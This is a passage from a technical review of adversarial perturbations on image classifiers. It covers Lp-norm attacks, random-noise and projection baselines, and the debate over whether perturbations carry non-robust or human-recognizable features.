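Under L1, every corner of the ball is a change to a single value, as *SAIF* (2022) describes, so without pixel limits, ten Frank-Wolfe steps from the original image can change at most ten values. With the limits, s is the best step that Croce and Hein derived, and finding it requires only sorting the values by gradient. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) used Frank-Wolfe for its L1 attack because this was easier than projecting onto a ball cut off by the pixel limits.

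Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, extended the approach to every p above 1. Their purpose was to show people what would make a network choose another class, so they wanted changes that were easy to see and confined to the object. If r_i is the distance that value i can move in its chosen direction before reaching 0 or 1, the best step is

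|δ_i| = min( r_i , (|w_i| / (p·μ))^(1/(p−1)) ).

The number μ is the same for all values and is chosen so that the step's norm equals ε where the limits allow it. For the four-value picture above, with p = 1.5 and a radius of 1, the best step is about (0.30, 0.76, 0.19, −0.19). The first value stops at its limit, which leaves more of the radius for the others. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, building the limits into the step gave a small but consistent improvement over clipping afterwards. They also adjusted γ automatically during the search, which removed the need to tune it for each network.

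A photograph of a dung beetle was perturbed under three norms to increase a robust network's confidence in the correct class. The L1 perturbation gave isolated pixels extreme, unnatural colours, the L2 perturbation altered the background, and the L1.5 perturbation changed few pixels outside the beetle. Eighteen volunteers compared the norms on other pictures and found L1.5 the most realistic and subtle.

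### Sparse or smooth?

Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5 as a compromise and did not compare it with nearby values of p. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) measured how perturbations change as p goes from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of nine network designs, five convolutional and four transformers, on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of flower and German traffic sign photographs.

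Equal radii are not comparable across norms, so Duhme and colleagues chose a radius for each network, dataset and value of p that cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. A network that was right 90% of the time would drop to 30% under every norm. The perturbations were therefore about equally damaging but differed in form.

Sparsity was measured with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure. The Gini index measures how unequally the total change is shared among the values. The Hoyer measure compares the L1 and L2 norms, and it is 0 if all changes are equal in size and 1 if only one value has changed. On the Hoyer measure, the four perturbations in the worked example score 0 under L∞, 0.29 under L2, 0.67 under L1.5 and 1 under L1. Both measures largely ignore tiny changes, which an L0 count would include.

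They measured smoothness with three metrics of their own. Two measure how much a perturbation changes when it is blurred or its fine detail is removed. The third measures how well a linear estimate from neighbouring pixels predicts each pixel.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, but it also had a peak near 1.3. For each network and dataset, Duhme and colleagues rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p whose lowest score was highest. The best values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5:

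- **Convolutional networks** clustered tightly around 1.3, with or without adversarial training.
- **Transformers** varied more and were often between 1.4 and 1.5. One of them had an average of 1.3 with ordinary training and 1.7 with adversarial training.

Adversarial training also made sparse attacks less effective. At values of p near 1, attacks on the adversarially trained networks had to change a much larger share of the pixels, and for transformers they had to change almost the whole image.

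The method for choosing the best p favours the middle of the range. If the rescaling sets the lowest result on each measure to 0, as seems likely, then the least smooth norm and the least sparse norm both get a lowest score of 0 and cannot be chosen. These norms are usually near the two ends of the range, so an intermediate p would come out best even if the trade-off between smoothness and sparsity were perfectly even. The smoothness measures also depend on the perturbation's strength. Halving every change in a perturbation halves its roughness score, so a fainter perturbation counts as smoother even if the pattern is the same.

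The results near p = 1 are also hard to interpret because the attack algorithm changed there. Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD at p = 1 and the Frank-Wolfe attack of Boreiko and colleagues from p = 1.01 upwards, and both sparsity and smoothness jumped between these two points. They attribute most of the unexpected behaviour of sparsity to the change of algorithm, but this cannot explain why sparsity fell as p decreased from 1.3 to 1.01, where the algorithm stayed the same. One possible reason is that each Frank-Wolfe step near p = 1 selects a different few values, and the final perturbation is a mixture of many such steps.

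Their text is also inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser results. One passage describes the L1-APGD perturbations as less sparse than the Frank-Wolfe ones at p = 1.01, and another, referring to the same graph, describes them as more sparse. A simple count of changed pixels agreed with the first description for most networks. (The step formula printed in the paper also omits the exponent 1/(p−1), which the proof by Boreiko and colleagues includes.)

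Duhme and colleagues did not show the images to people, so the range from 1.3 to 1.5 is best only by their five measures. Sen and colleagues found that visibility also depends on where the changes are, so sparsity is an especially uncertain guide to it.

### Spreading out an L1 perturbation

If an L1 radius does not require concentrated changes, an attack might succeed without them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this in October 2026 by adding a cap on the change to any single value. Their perturbations had to stay within an L1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 20 on ImageNet, and within a cap c under L∞. The projection first soft-thresholds each change and then clips it to the cap and the pixel limits:

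δ_i = clip( sign(v_i) · max(|v_i| − λ, 0) )

Here v is the perturbation before projection. As before, λ is 0 if clipping alone brings the total within the radius. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes the total equal to the radius.

Three L1 attacks on six ordinary networks gave 18 combinations, each tested with caps on the largest change, from 64/255 down to 2/255. In every combination, at least one cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. At the tightest cap that met this threshold in each combination, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change fell by 80%.

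Shirian and colleagues measured the spread of each perturbation by dividing its squared L1 norm by its squared L2 norm. The result is k if k values change by equal amounts. By this measure, the median perturbation covered nearly three times as many values as before.

Capping the change to each value had an especially large effect on L1-APGD perturbations for an ImageNet network. Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with the same total change, so the capped ones were not just weaker. A cap of 4/255 lowered the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016. It raised the effective number of changed values from 215 to 1,770, still only about 1% of the values in the image.

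The capped images were also closer to the originals according to LPIPS, the learned distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used. For L1-APGD on the same network, the median LPIPS distance fell from 0.0155 to 0.0049, while the success rate fell from 89.4% to 85.5%. LPIPS also fell for the other two attacks. This suggests that the spread-out changes would be harder to see, but Shirian and colleagues did not test people either.

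The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10, clipping finished L1-APGD perturbations to 16/255 gave a success rate of 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the attack applied the cap throughout. For an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, the success rate was 3.8% with clipping and 91.9% with the cap applied throughout. Clipping removes part of the change, which a search under the cap can instead move to other values.

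Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap. On an ImageNet transformer, the success rate of L1-APGD rose from 63.5% to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack had failed to find some perturbations that work. The concentrated look of an L1 perturbation may therefore come as much from the search method as from the norm.

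For a network adversarially trained against L1 perturbations, L1-APGD still kept over 95% of its success at a cap of 32/255. For two networks trained against L∞ perturbations, it kept less than 95% at every cap tested. This is probably because L∞ training had made these networks resistant to small changes to many values at once, so the attack needed large changes to a few.

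## What random noise and projected images show

An attack searches a norm ball for a change that misleads a particular network, so the result depends on both the network and the ball. Two simpler methods sample the ball without using a network. One adds random noise of the same norm, and the other projects a picture of a different class onto the ball around the original image.

### Why a random direction does so little

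Under L2, the best small perturbation of length ε points along the gradient w and raises the loss by about ε‖w‖₂. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction raises it by c·ε‖w‖₂, where c is the fraction of its length that lies along the gradient.

We can find the typical size of c by taking d perpendicular directions, with the gradient as the first. By Pythagoras, the squares of the d fractions add up to 1. A random perturbation is equally likely to lie along any of these directions, so each square averages 1/d, and c is typically about 1/√d in size. A random perturbation therefore has about 1/28 of the best perturbation's effect on MNIST, 1/55 on CIFAR-10 and 1/388 on ImageNet, and half the time it lowers the loss.

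If the loss stayed linear, noise would need to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to have the same effect. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that this is also approximately true for networks whose decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is nearly flat. They tested a more general version, in which an attack can only combine m randomly chosen directions. These directions capture about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, so the smallest successful perturbation should be about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one, or ten times as long when m is 1% of d. For four networks, the measured lengths were on average 4% to 10% above the prediction.

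Searching even a few random directions can therefore produce a much less visible perturbation than random noise. Fawzi and colleagues needed plainly visible random noise to make a network classify a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke. When the attack could combine just ten random directions, the change was much harder to see. In another test, the attack could only combine copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. It found a combination that made the network classify the picture as a pineapple, though the picture looked the same. That perturbation depicted something only because the experimenters had restricted it to words.

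### Random noise under L∞ and L1

The usual random control under L∞ changes each value by +ε or −ε with equal probability. The typical effect on the loss is ε‖w‖₂, compared with ε‖w‖₁ for the best choice of signs. If all the gradient's entries are equal in size, their ratio is again 1/√d. For a gradient that points in a random direction, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) implies a ratio of about 1/(0.8√d), or 1/310 on ImageNet. The gap shrinks if the gradient is concentrated in a few values. If the network responds to only one value, random signs do as well as the best perturbation half the time.

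Under L1, "random noise" could mean quite different things. The table shows three ways to draw noise with an L1 norm of 12 on CIFAR-10, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| How the noise is drawn | Size of the changes | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values change equally, with random signs | 1/255 each | 0.22 |
| Uniformly from the L1 ball | 1/255 on average, about 9/255 at most | 0.31 |
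| Twelve random values change by 1 | 1 each | 3.5 |

The first two would be nearly impossible to see, while the third would scatter a dozen brightly coloured dots over a small picture. In all three cases the typical effect on the loss is the L2 length times ‖w‖₂/√d, so the dots have about 16 times the effect of the even noise. Uniform L1 noise changes every value, so it isn't strictly sparse, although Franceschi and colleagues describe it that way and compare it to the black and white specks known as salt-and-pepper noise. Many of the changes are tiny, and at this radius, saving the image with 8 bits per value would erase about 40% of them.

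Researchers who use random L1 noise as a control should therefore state how they drew it. Whichever method they use, the noise is far weaker than the best L1 perturbation, which changes only the values with the largest gradients. Uniform noise is weaker by a factor of order √(2d ln d), or about 1,900 on ImageNet.

### Tests on real networks

These calculations assume a flat boundary, and real networks follow them only roughly. Franceschi and colleagues measured how large uniform noise had to be before 1.5% of the draws changed the answer of VGG-19, an ImageNet network. Their formula, with a constant fitted on a simple digit classifier, predicted the result well for every norm they tried. Under L2, the formula puts the required noise at about 200 times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. This ratio is below 388 because it depends on the 1.5% of draws that point most towards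 the boundary, not on a typical draw.

They also found that VGG-19 usually gave the same classification after they reduced photographs to 3 bits, which visibly distorts the images. The rounding errors behave much like random noise in an L∞ ball.

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations image by image. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes, such as airplanes and cats. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with all 1,000 classes. They first moved each image along the gradient until the network's classification changed, and recorded the L2 distance. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of that distance. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume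 is near its surface, so nearly all of these perturbations were almost as long as the radius.

The table shows the share of test images for which at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer. It includes only images on which the gradient perturbation had already fooled the network. The figures for the smaller datasets are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | d | 2 times the adversarial length | 5 times | 10 times |
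|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 784 | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

These percentages overstate how often noise changes the network's answer, because a single success in 2,000 tries is enough to count. In one CIFAR-10 example with perturbations ten times the adversarial length, 4.15% changed the answer for a picture of a cat and 0.2% for an airplane. Noise of this size can make a picture harder for people to recognize than for the network. Sutton and colleagues remark that it was hard to make out the airplane in a noisy picture that the network still classified correctly.

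If the boundary were flat, the best of 2,000 random draws would typically have about 3.4/√d of its length along the gradient. Noise would then start to succeed at about 8 times the adversarial length on Fashion MNIST, 16 times on CIFAR-10 and 114 times on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks are the hardest to fool with noise, but the 41% for CIFAR-10 at ten times the adversarial length is far higher than it would be with a flat boundary. One likely reason is that Sutton and colleagues searched along a single gradient direction for each image, so a shorter adversarial perturbation may often have existed. The boundaries are also curved, which could make noise more or less effective.

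They also added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures during training. This hardly reduced the networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, and large noise made the networks less accurate on unaltered images.

### Why static depicts nothing

Sutton and colleagues also prove a bound that helps to explain what people see in random noise. If a perturbation is drawn uniformly from an L2 ball, the chance that it reaches at least a fraction r of the radius along a given direction is at most

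½ · (1 − r²)^(d/2).

For r = 0.1, this is about one in ten million on CIFAR-10 and less than 10^−328 on ImageNet. They apply the bound to the direction of the nearest boundary, but it holds for any direction fixed in advance, including the one from a photograph of a cat to a photograph of a dog. A random perturbation will practically never contain even a tenth of the change needed to produce the dog. The same is true of any other particular picture, so people see only grain.

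A random control can show that a perturbation's size alone does not explain its effect. If an adversarial perturbation changes an answer and random noise of the same norm does not, the arrangement of the changes must matter. The control can also show what a typical image in the ball looks like. For example, Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's labels are stable under random noise up to an L2 norm of 30. But this does not establish that labels are stable for the rare images in the same ball that random sampling would never find.

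### A shower curtain at 16/255

Some of these rare images are easy to make without a network. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) used two families of patterns from computer graphics, where programmers generate textures such as clouds or marble from short formulas. Perlin noise blends smoothly between random values on a grid, and they applied a sine function to turn it into winding bands. Gabor noise adds up many copies of a small striped patch. Each family has only four adjustable parameters, and no pattern changed any pixel value by more than 16/255.

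In one example, a network classified a photograph of a tabby cat as "tabby" with a probability of 0.71. Adding a pattern to the photograph changed the top label to "shower curtain", with a probability of 0.24. Tramèr and colleagues cite this as a case where a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain print, whereas random noise of the same size is meaningless.

It is less clear that the picture stopped showing a cat. The network still assigned three kinds of cat a combined probability of 0.35, more than it assigned to the curtain. "Cat" and "curtain" could both reasonably describe a curtain with a cat printed on it. Neither group reports asking people to label the picture.

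The random control for these patterns changed every pixel value by +16/255 or −16/255, which gave it the largest L2 norm possible within the L∞ limit of 16/255. The Inception v3 network misclassified 22.3% of 5,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. The table shows its error rate when Co and colleagues added the same perturbation to every photograph. They chose the parameters for the two kinds of pattern at random.

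| Perturbation | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor patterns | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin patterns | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

The random signs raised the error rate by less than 5 percentage points, with little variation between draws. The median Perlin pattern raised it by 35 points.

One reason stripes and static differ so much is that static averages out. In a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the average of 100 random changes of ±16/255 is typically only 1.6/255. Inside a band ten pixels wide, every change has the same sign, so the whole patch becomes lighter or darker by the full 16/255. Anything that pools information from neighbouring pixels, whether a network or an eye, will respond more strongly to the band. Co and colleagues note that patterns with broad bands also seem more visible to people than fine patterns of equal norm.

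The network's mistakes are only weak evidence of what a pattern depicts. With Perlin patterns, the network often answered "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain", which do suit the patterns' winding bands. But for about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the network gave its most common wrong answer for no more than a tenth of the photographs. Co and colleagues therefore think most of the patterns disturb simple features, such as edges, that the network uses for many classes.

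### Moving one picture towards another

The second procedure starts from a meaningful direction. Let x be a photograph of a cat and z a photograph of a dog. The change from x to z is z − x, which is usually far too large for the ball, so we project it onto the ball. The projections described earlier (rescaling for L2, clipping for L∞ and soft-thresholding for L1) each preserve different aspects of the dog.

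**L2 gives a faint blend.** Rescaling the change to length ε produces the image

(1 − t)·x + t·z, where t = ε/‖z − x‖₂.

If the two photographs have a root-mean-square difference of 0.35 per value, their distance on ImageNet is 0.35 × 388, or about 136. This is close to the typical distance of 130 that Gaziv and colleagues measured. At a radius of 30, t = 0.22, and the blend looks like a double exposure in which the dog has 22% of its normal contrast and the cat has 78%. At a radius of 3, the dog's share is about 2%. Gaziv and colleagues used such blends as a baseline in their tests on people, and the blends did not make people report the second class more often at radii up to 30.

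**L∞ keeps a low-contrast outline.** Clipping limits each change to ε, and most differences between two photographs are much larger than that. If the differences follow a bell curve with the same spread of 0.35, about 86% exceed a radius of 16/255. The perturbation is then almost two-tone, 16/255 lighter where the dog photograph is brighter than the cat photograph and 16/255 darker where it is dimmer. The dog's silhouette survives against a plain background, but most of its shading is lost. The cat's edges also appear where the cat has strong detail, because the sign of each change depends on both photographs.

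**L1 changes only the most different pixels.** With a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10 and the same bell curve, soft-thresholding removes every difference below about 0.75, so only about 100 of the 3,072 values change. These are the places where one picture is nearly black and the other nearly white. Even they change only partway, because copying them in full would use up the radius after about a dozen values. The resulting scattered specks are unlikely to look like a dog.

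If people recognize the second class in a projected picture, the ball contains an image of that class, but it may still contain one if they don't. Projection finds the point in the ball closest to one particular photograph in Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of resemblance. It also uses much of the radius to change the background. The pineapple that replaced a goldfinch at an L2 norm of 19 was in full contrast because only a small area changed, whereas blending in a whole photograph at that norm would give the photograph a weight of about 0.14.

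The second picture also matters. In an experiment on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated, shifted and resized digits of other classes to find a close match for each original, then moved the original towards the match within an L∞ radius of 0.4. Strokes found only in the match can reach at most 40% strength, while strokes found only in the original keep 60%, so the original's strokes are still stronger.

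At least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 such images. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within the same radius, and the raters agreed on a new label for 88% of them. So the ball around a digit often contained a convincing picture of another digit that the projection did not produce.

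## What perturbations of ordinary networks contain

A perturbation made against one ordinary network usually looks like static, even with the contrast turned up, but it affects the network far more than random noise of the same norm. There are two main explanations for the difference. One is that the perturbation carries patterns that help predict the class but mean nothing to people. The other is that it carries features people would recognize if noise did not hide them.

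### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

The first account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above 0, so that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above 0 when an attacker changes every image within the radius to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

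The simplest feature f(x) is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w. Within an L2 radius of ε, an attacker can lower y·f(x) by up to ε‖w‖₂. If the average of y·f(x) is 0.3 and ε‖w‖₂ is 0.5, the attack can lower the average to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training uses only unperturbed images, where the average is 0.3, so the network still learns to use the feature.

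### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether perturbations carry such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, gave each of its training images a target class, and perturbed the image until the network favoured that class. The L2 radius was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine broad classes. They then replaced each image's label with its target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might now have the label "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

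In one version the targets were random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so it was "deer" for every cat and "bird" for every automobile.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more striking because a network that learned only what people see in those training images would call every cat a deer and get almost every test image wrong. To reach 43.7%, the trained network must have learned something about deer from the perturbations that also holds for real photographs of deer.

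Ilyas and colleagues also did roughly the reverse. They built training images that kept only the features a robust network used, then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. It correctly classified 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 21.9% under attack at an L2 radius of 0.5. A network trained on the original images scored 0% under the same attack. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the patterns in the training images.

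Non-robust features could also explain why perturbations transfer, meaning that a perturbation made against one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar images would learn similar features, so the same change would reverse those features in both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations.

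### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, gave another possible explanation for the random-target result. Random labels start out unrelated to the visible features, so even a faint nudge towards the target class gives the new network something to learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set with random targets and 6.8% with fixed targets. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) Robust features can therefore account for a good part of the random-target result. The fixed-target result showed no sign of them, although a nonlinear classifier might have found more.

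Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a perturbation can fool a network without containing anything useful. Each step of his attack pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, with these results at an L∞ radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
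|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The network trained on his perturbed images learned what a person would have learned from them. It labeled cats "deer", and made the corresponding mistake for the other classes, on 75.9% of the test images. Even with the standard attack, the new network made these mistakes more often (40.4%) than it answered correctly, so the visible content had more influence than the perturbations. With L2 perturbations of radius 2.5, correct answers were slightly more common than these mistakes (33.2% against 27.3%).

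Nakkiran also built a dataset of nearly all-black and nearly all-white images in which 10% of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ranged from about −1 to 1. A simple classifier could withstand any change of up to 0.9 per value, but a deep network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels failed with changes of only 0.01. The data contained no subtle pattern for the attack to exploit, so the weakness came from the training.

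Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, the original team, accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They said their claim was that useful features exist and cause part of the problem, so fixing faults in training will not remove it, and that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations consist of such features. Eric Wallace had suggested that the new network was just copying the first one. They replied that this restated their own hypothesis, since copying the first network's features would help on real photographs only if those features were useful there.

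None of this explains why people cannot see the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people's eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that they may be unable to take in fine detail spread over a whole image.

### Averaging 2,700 perturbations

According to the second account, people can recognize some of the content once the noise is gone. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, removed it by averaging perturbations of the same image from many networks:

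V(x) = 1/(m·n) × the sum of V_i(x + N_ij) over i = 1, …, m and j = 1, …, n

Here V_i is the perturbation made against network i, and N_ij is a fresh sample of weak random noise added to the image before the attack. With m = 270 ordinary ImageNet networks and n = 10 noisy copies of the image per network, each average combines 2,700 perturbations. If each perturbation were a common pattern plus independent noise, averaging would leave the pattern unchanged and reduce the noise by a factor of √2,700, or about 52.

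Menn and colleagues did this for 200 photographs from 20 classes, using untargeted attacks. For the test with people, they used the basic iterative method, a form of projected gradient descent, with an L∞ radius of 0.02 (about 5/255). They inverted each averaged perturbation, so that light areas became dark, and gave it the brightness and contrast of a typical photograph. Twelve people saw each resulting picture on its own and chose one of the 20 classes. After the highest and lowest scores in each group were dropped, people chose the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

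They also gave the pictures to VGG-16, which had not been used to make them, and limited it to the same 20 classes.

| Attack | Perturbation from one network | Averaged perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

The 5.5% is a baseline for VGG-16 only, because people did not label the single-network perturbations. Choosing from a list is also easier than naming an object unprompted. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which close to 90% of participants picked the network's label over the alternatives more often than chance, even though the images seemed uninterpretable at first. Still, 80.7% accuracy with 20 options is hard to explain unless the pictures look a good deal like the objects.

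Menn and colleagues left out the usual limits on pixel values because those limits could by themselves produce such a likeness. Under them, an attack can only darken white areas and lighten black ones, so inverting the perturbation would give a faint copy of the photograph, whatever the attack's objective. They also repeated the procedure without adding noise to the photographs, and the objects still appeared, though less clearly.

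### Masking and generation

The averaged untargeted perturbations looked like photographic negatives of the original object. Adding a faint negative of a shark to a picture of a shark lowers the shark's contrast, which weakens the evidence for the correct class. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect.

Targeted perturbations mainly showed a generation effect, meaning they added features of the target class. When the attack pushed an image of a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned the cat's fur orange, strengthened its stripes and changed its eyes from blue to orange. When the target was "cock", a hen gained a larger, redder crest and brighter feathers. Menn and colleagues enlarged these changes for display until the biggest was 0.5, so the actual changes were much fainter.

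The evidence for generation is weaker than the evidence for masking. It consists of examples using pairs of similar animals, with no test of whether people could name the target class. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, and they vary between networks, so the added features tend to cancel out when the perturbations are averaged. Masking is more consistent because the object to be hidden is the same for every network.

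The amount of visible content also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, perturbations from a single network already showed recognizable strokes. A test network assigned the original digit to 46% of the single-network perturbations made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and averaging did not increase this share. On CIFAR-10, the test networks classified single-network perturbations no better than chance, but reached 63% accuracy on averaged perturbations made with the basic iterative method.

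### Do the recognizable parts fool the network?

To test whether the averaged perturbations still worked as attacks, Menn and colleagues set every value to +0.02 or −0.02 according to its sign. Three networks that had not been used to make any of the perturbations classified 81.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Perturbations made against one other network, ResNet-50, lowered this to 63.3%, and the averaged perturbations lowered it to 13.2%. Because setting the values this way restores full strength even to those that averaging had reduced almost to zero, the test shows only that the pattern of signs is effective. The much fainter average itself might be less effective.

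They then used hand-drawn outlines to divide each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. The object covered about 45% of the image. Across the three attacks, perturbing only the object lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Perturbing only the background, although it was larger, lowered accuracy to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

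Menn and colleagues conclude that recognizable features are critical to the attack. But the outline separates the perturbation by location, not by whether people can recognize it. An unrecognizable pattern on the shark's body would also count as part of the object. Since networks rely mostly on the object to classify a photograph, changes there would probably do more damage whether or not people could recognize them.

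### Does averaging uncover or select?

Averaging perturbations cannot create a pattern that is absent from all of them. If V̄ is the average of a set of perturbations, their mean dot product with V̄ is exactly ‖V̄‖₂². The individual perturbations must therefore overlap with the averaged shark to some extent.

But a perturbation can overlap with a picture of a shark without depicting one. Menn and colleagues also averaged perturbations from a version of the one-pixel attack that changed three pixels at a time, and the masking effect appeared again in the ten images they tried. Three pixels can't depict an object, so this average is better understood as a map of where the networks are sensitive. Perturbations that change every pixel could contain a faint picture, but the recognizable average does not prove that they do.

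Besides removing random noise, averaging over the 270 networks shrinks any pattern that works against only one of them to 1/270 of its strength, however effective it was. ResNet-50 classified none of the photographs correctly under its own perturbations, but 13% under the averaged ones. Nakkiran's perturbations are an extreme case of patterns specific to one network, since they almost always fooled the attacked network but almost never fooled others.

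*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, an earlier version of the work (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), suggests that these network-specific patterns make up much of what looks like noise. Averaging a single network's perturbations over 1,000 noisy copies of an image revealed faint checkerboards. Averaging perturbations over 270 networks revealed objects, even with no noise added. Averaging over networks therefore selects the patterns they share, and these are the patterns people recognize.

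One can also average over images instead of networks. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, fitted one perturbation to many images so that a single ordinary network would assign them all to the same target class. Such perturbations cannot depend on the details of any one image. They developed regular geometric patterns, which resembled features of the target class after further refinement. The refinement concentrated the perturbation on regions that strongly activated the network's deeper layers, so the result is better evidence of what the network associates with the class than of what a standard attack produces.

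### Whether the two accounts conflict

A feature is non-robust if a small change can reverse its correlation with the class, whether or not people can recognize the feature. A slightly redder crest, for example, could be easy to reverse within the radius and still be recognizable once amplified. The two accounts are therefore compatible under this definition.

Researchers disagree about how much of the content is meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans. Menn and colleagues argued in 2022 that recognizable information was the key reason for the network's mistakes, but in the 2023 version of their paper they say only that it plays an important role and allow for other causes.

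Menn and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of the relabelling experiment. If a perturbation towards "deer" contains faint but real features of deer, a new network could learn them despite the misleading pictures. This is plausible, but their strongest evidence concerns untargeted perturbations, which hide the original object, while the relabelling experiment used targeted ones. Its fixed pairings of original and target classes also included some as different as automobile and bird, for which the generation effect is hardest to find.

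*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a third account that could explain both sets of results. In this account, networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The features therefore overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 40 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.2 raises "dog" by 40 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8, although nothing in the image looks like a dog. The perturbation would look like noise because it mixes many unrelated patterns, but a new network could still learn from it because each pattern is useful for something. If features overlap differently in different networks, averaging across networks would also cancel much of the mixture.

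Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. They also studied ResNet18, a real image classifier, using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a layer's activity into features. A many-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last layer they studied from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. They could not vary superposition in a real network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

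### Splitting a perturbation by its effect

Another way to examine a perturbation is to separate the part that affects the network from the part that doesn't. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, do this with projection onto a subspace. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the image x by a matrix A. Any perturbation v for which Av = 0 leaves the layer's output unchanged, and so leaves the network's answer unchanged too, however large v is. These "harmless" perturbations form a subspace. Projecting a perturbation δ onto this subspace, instead of onto a norm ball, gives the split

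δ = Pδ + (δ − Pδ).

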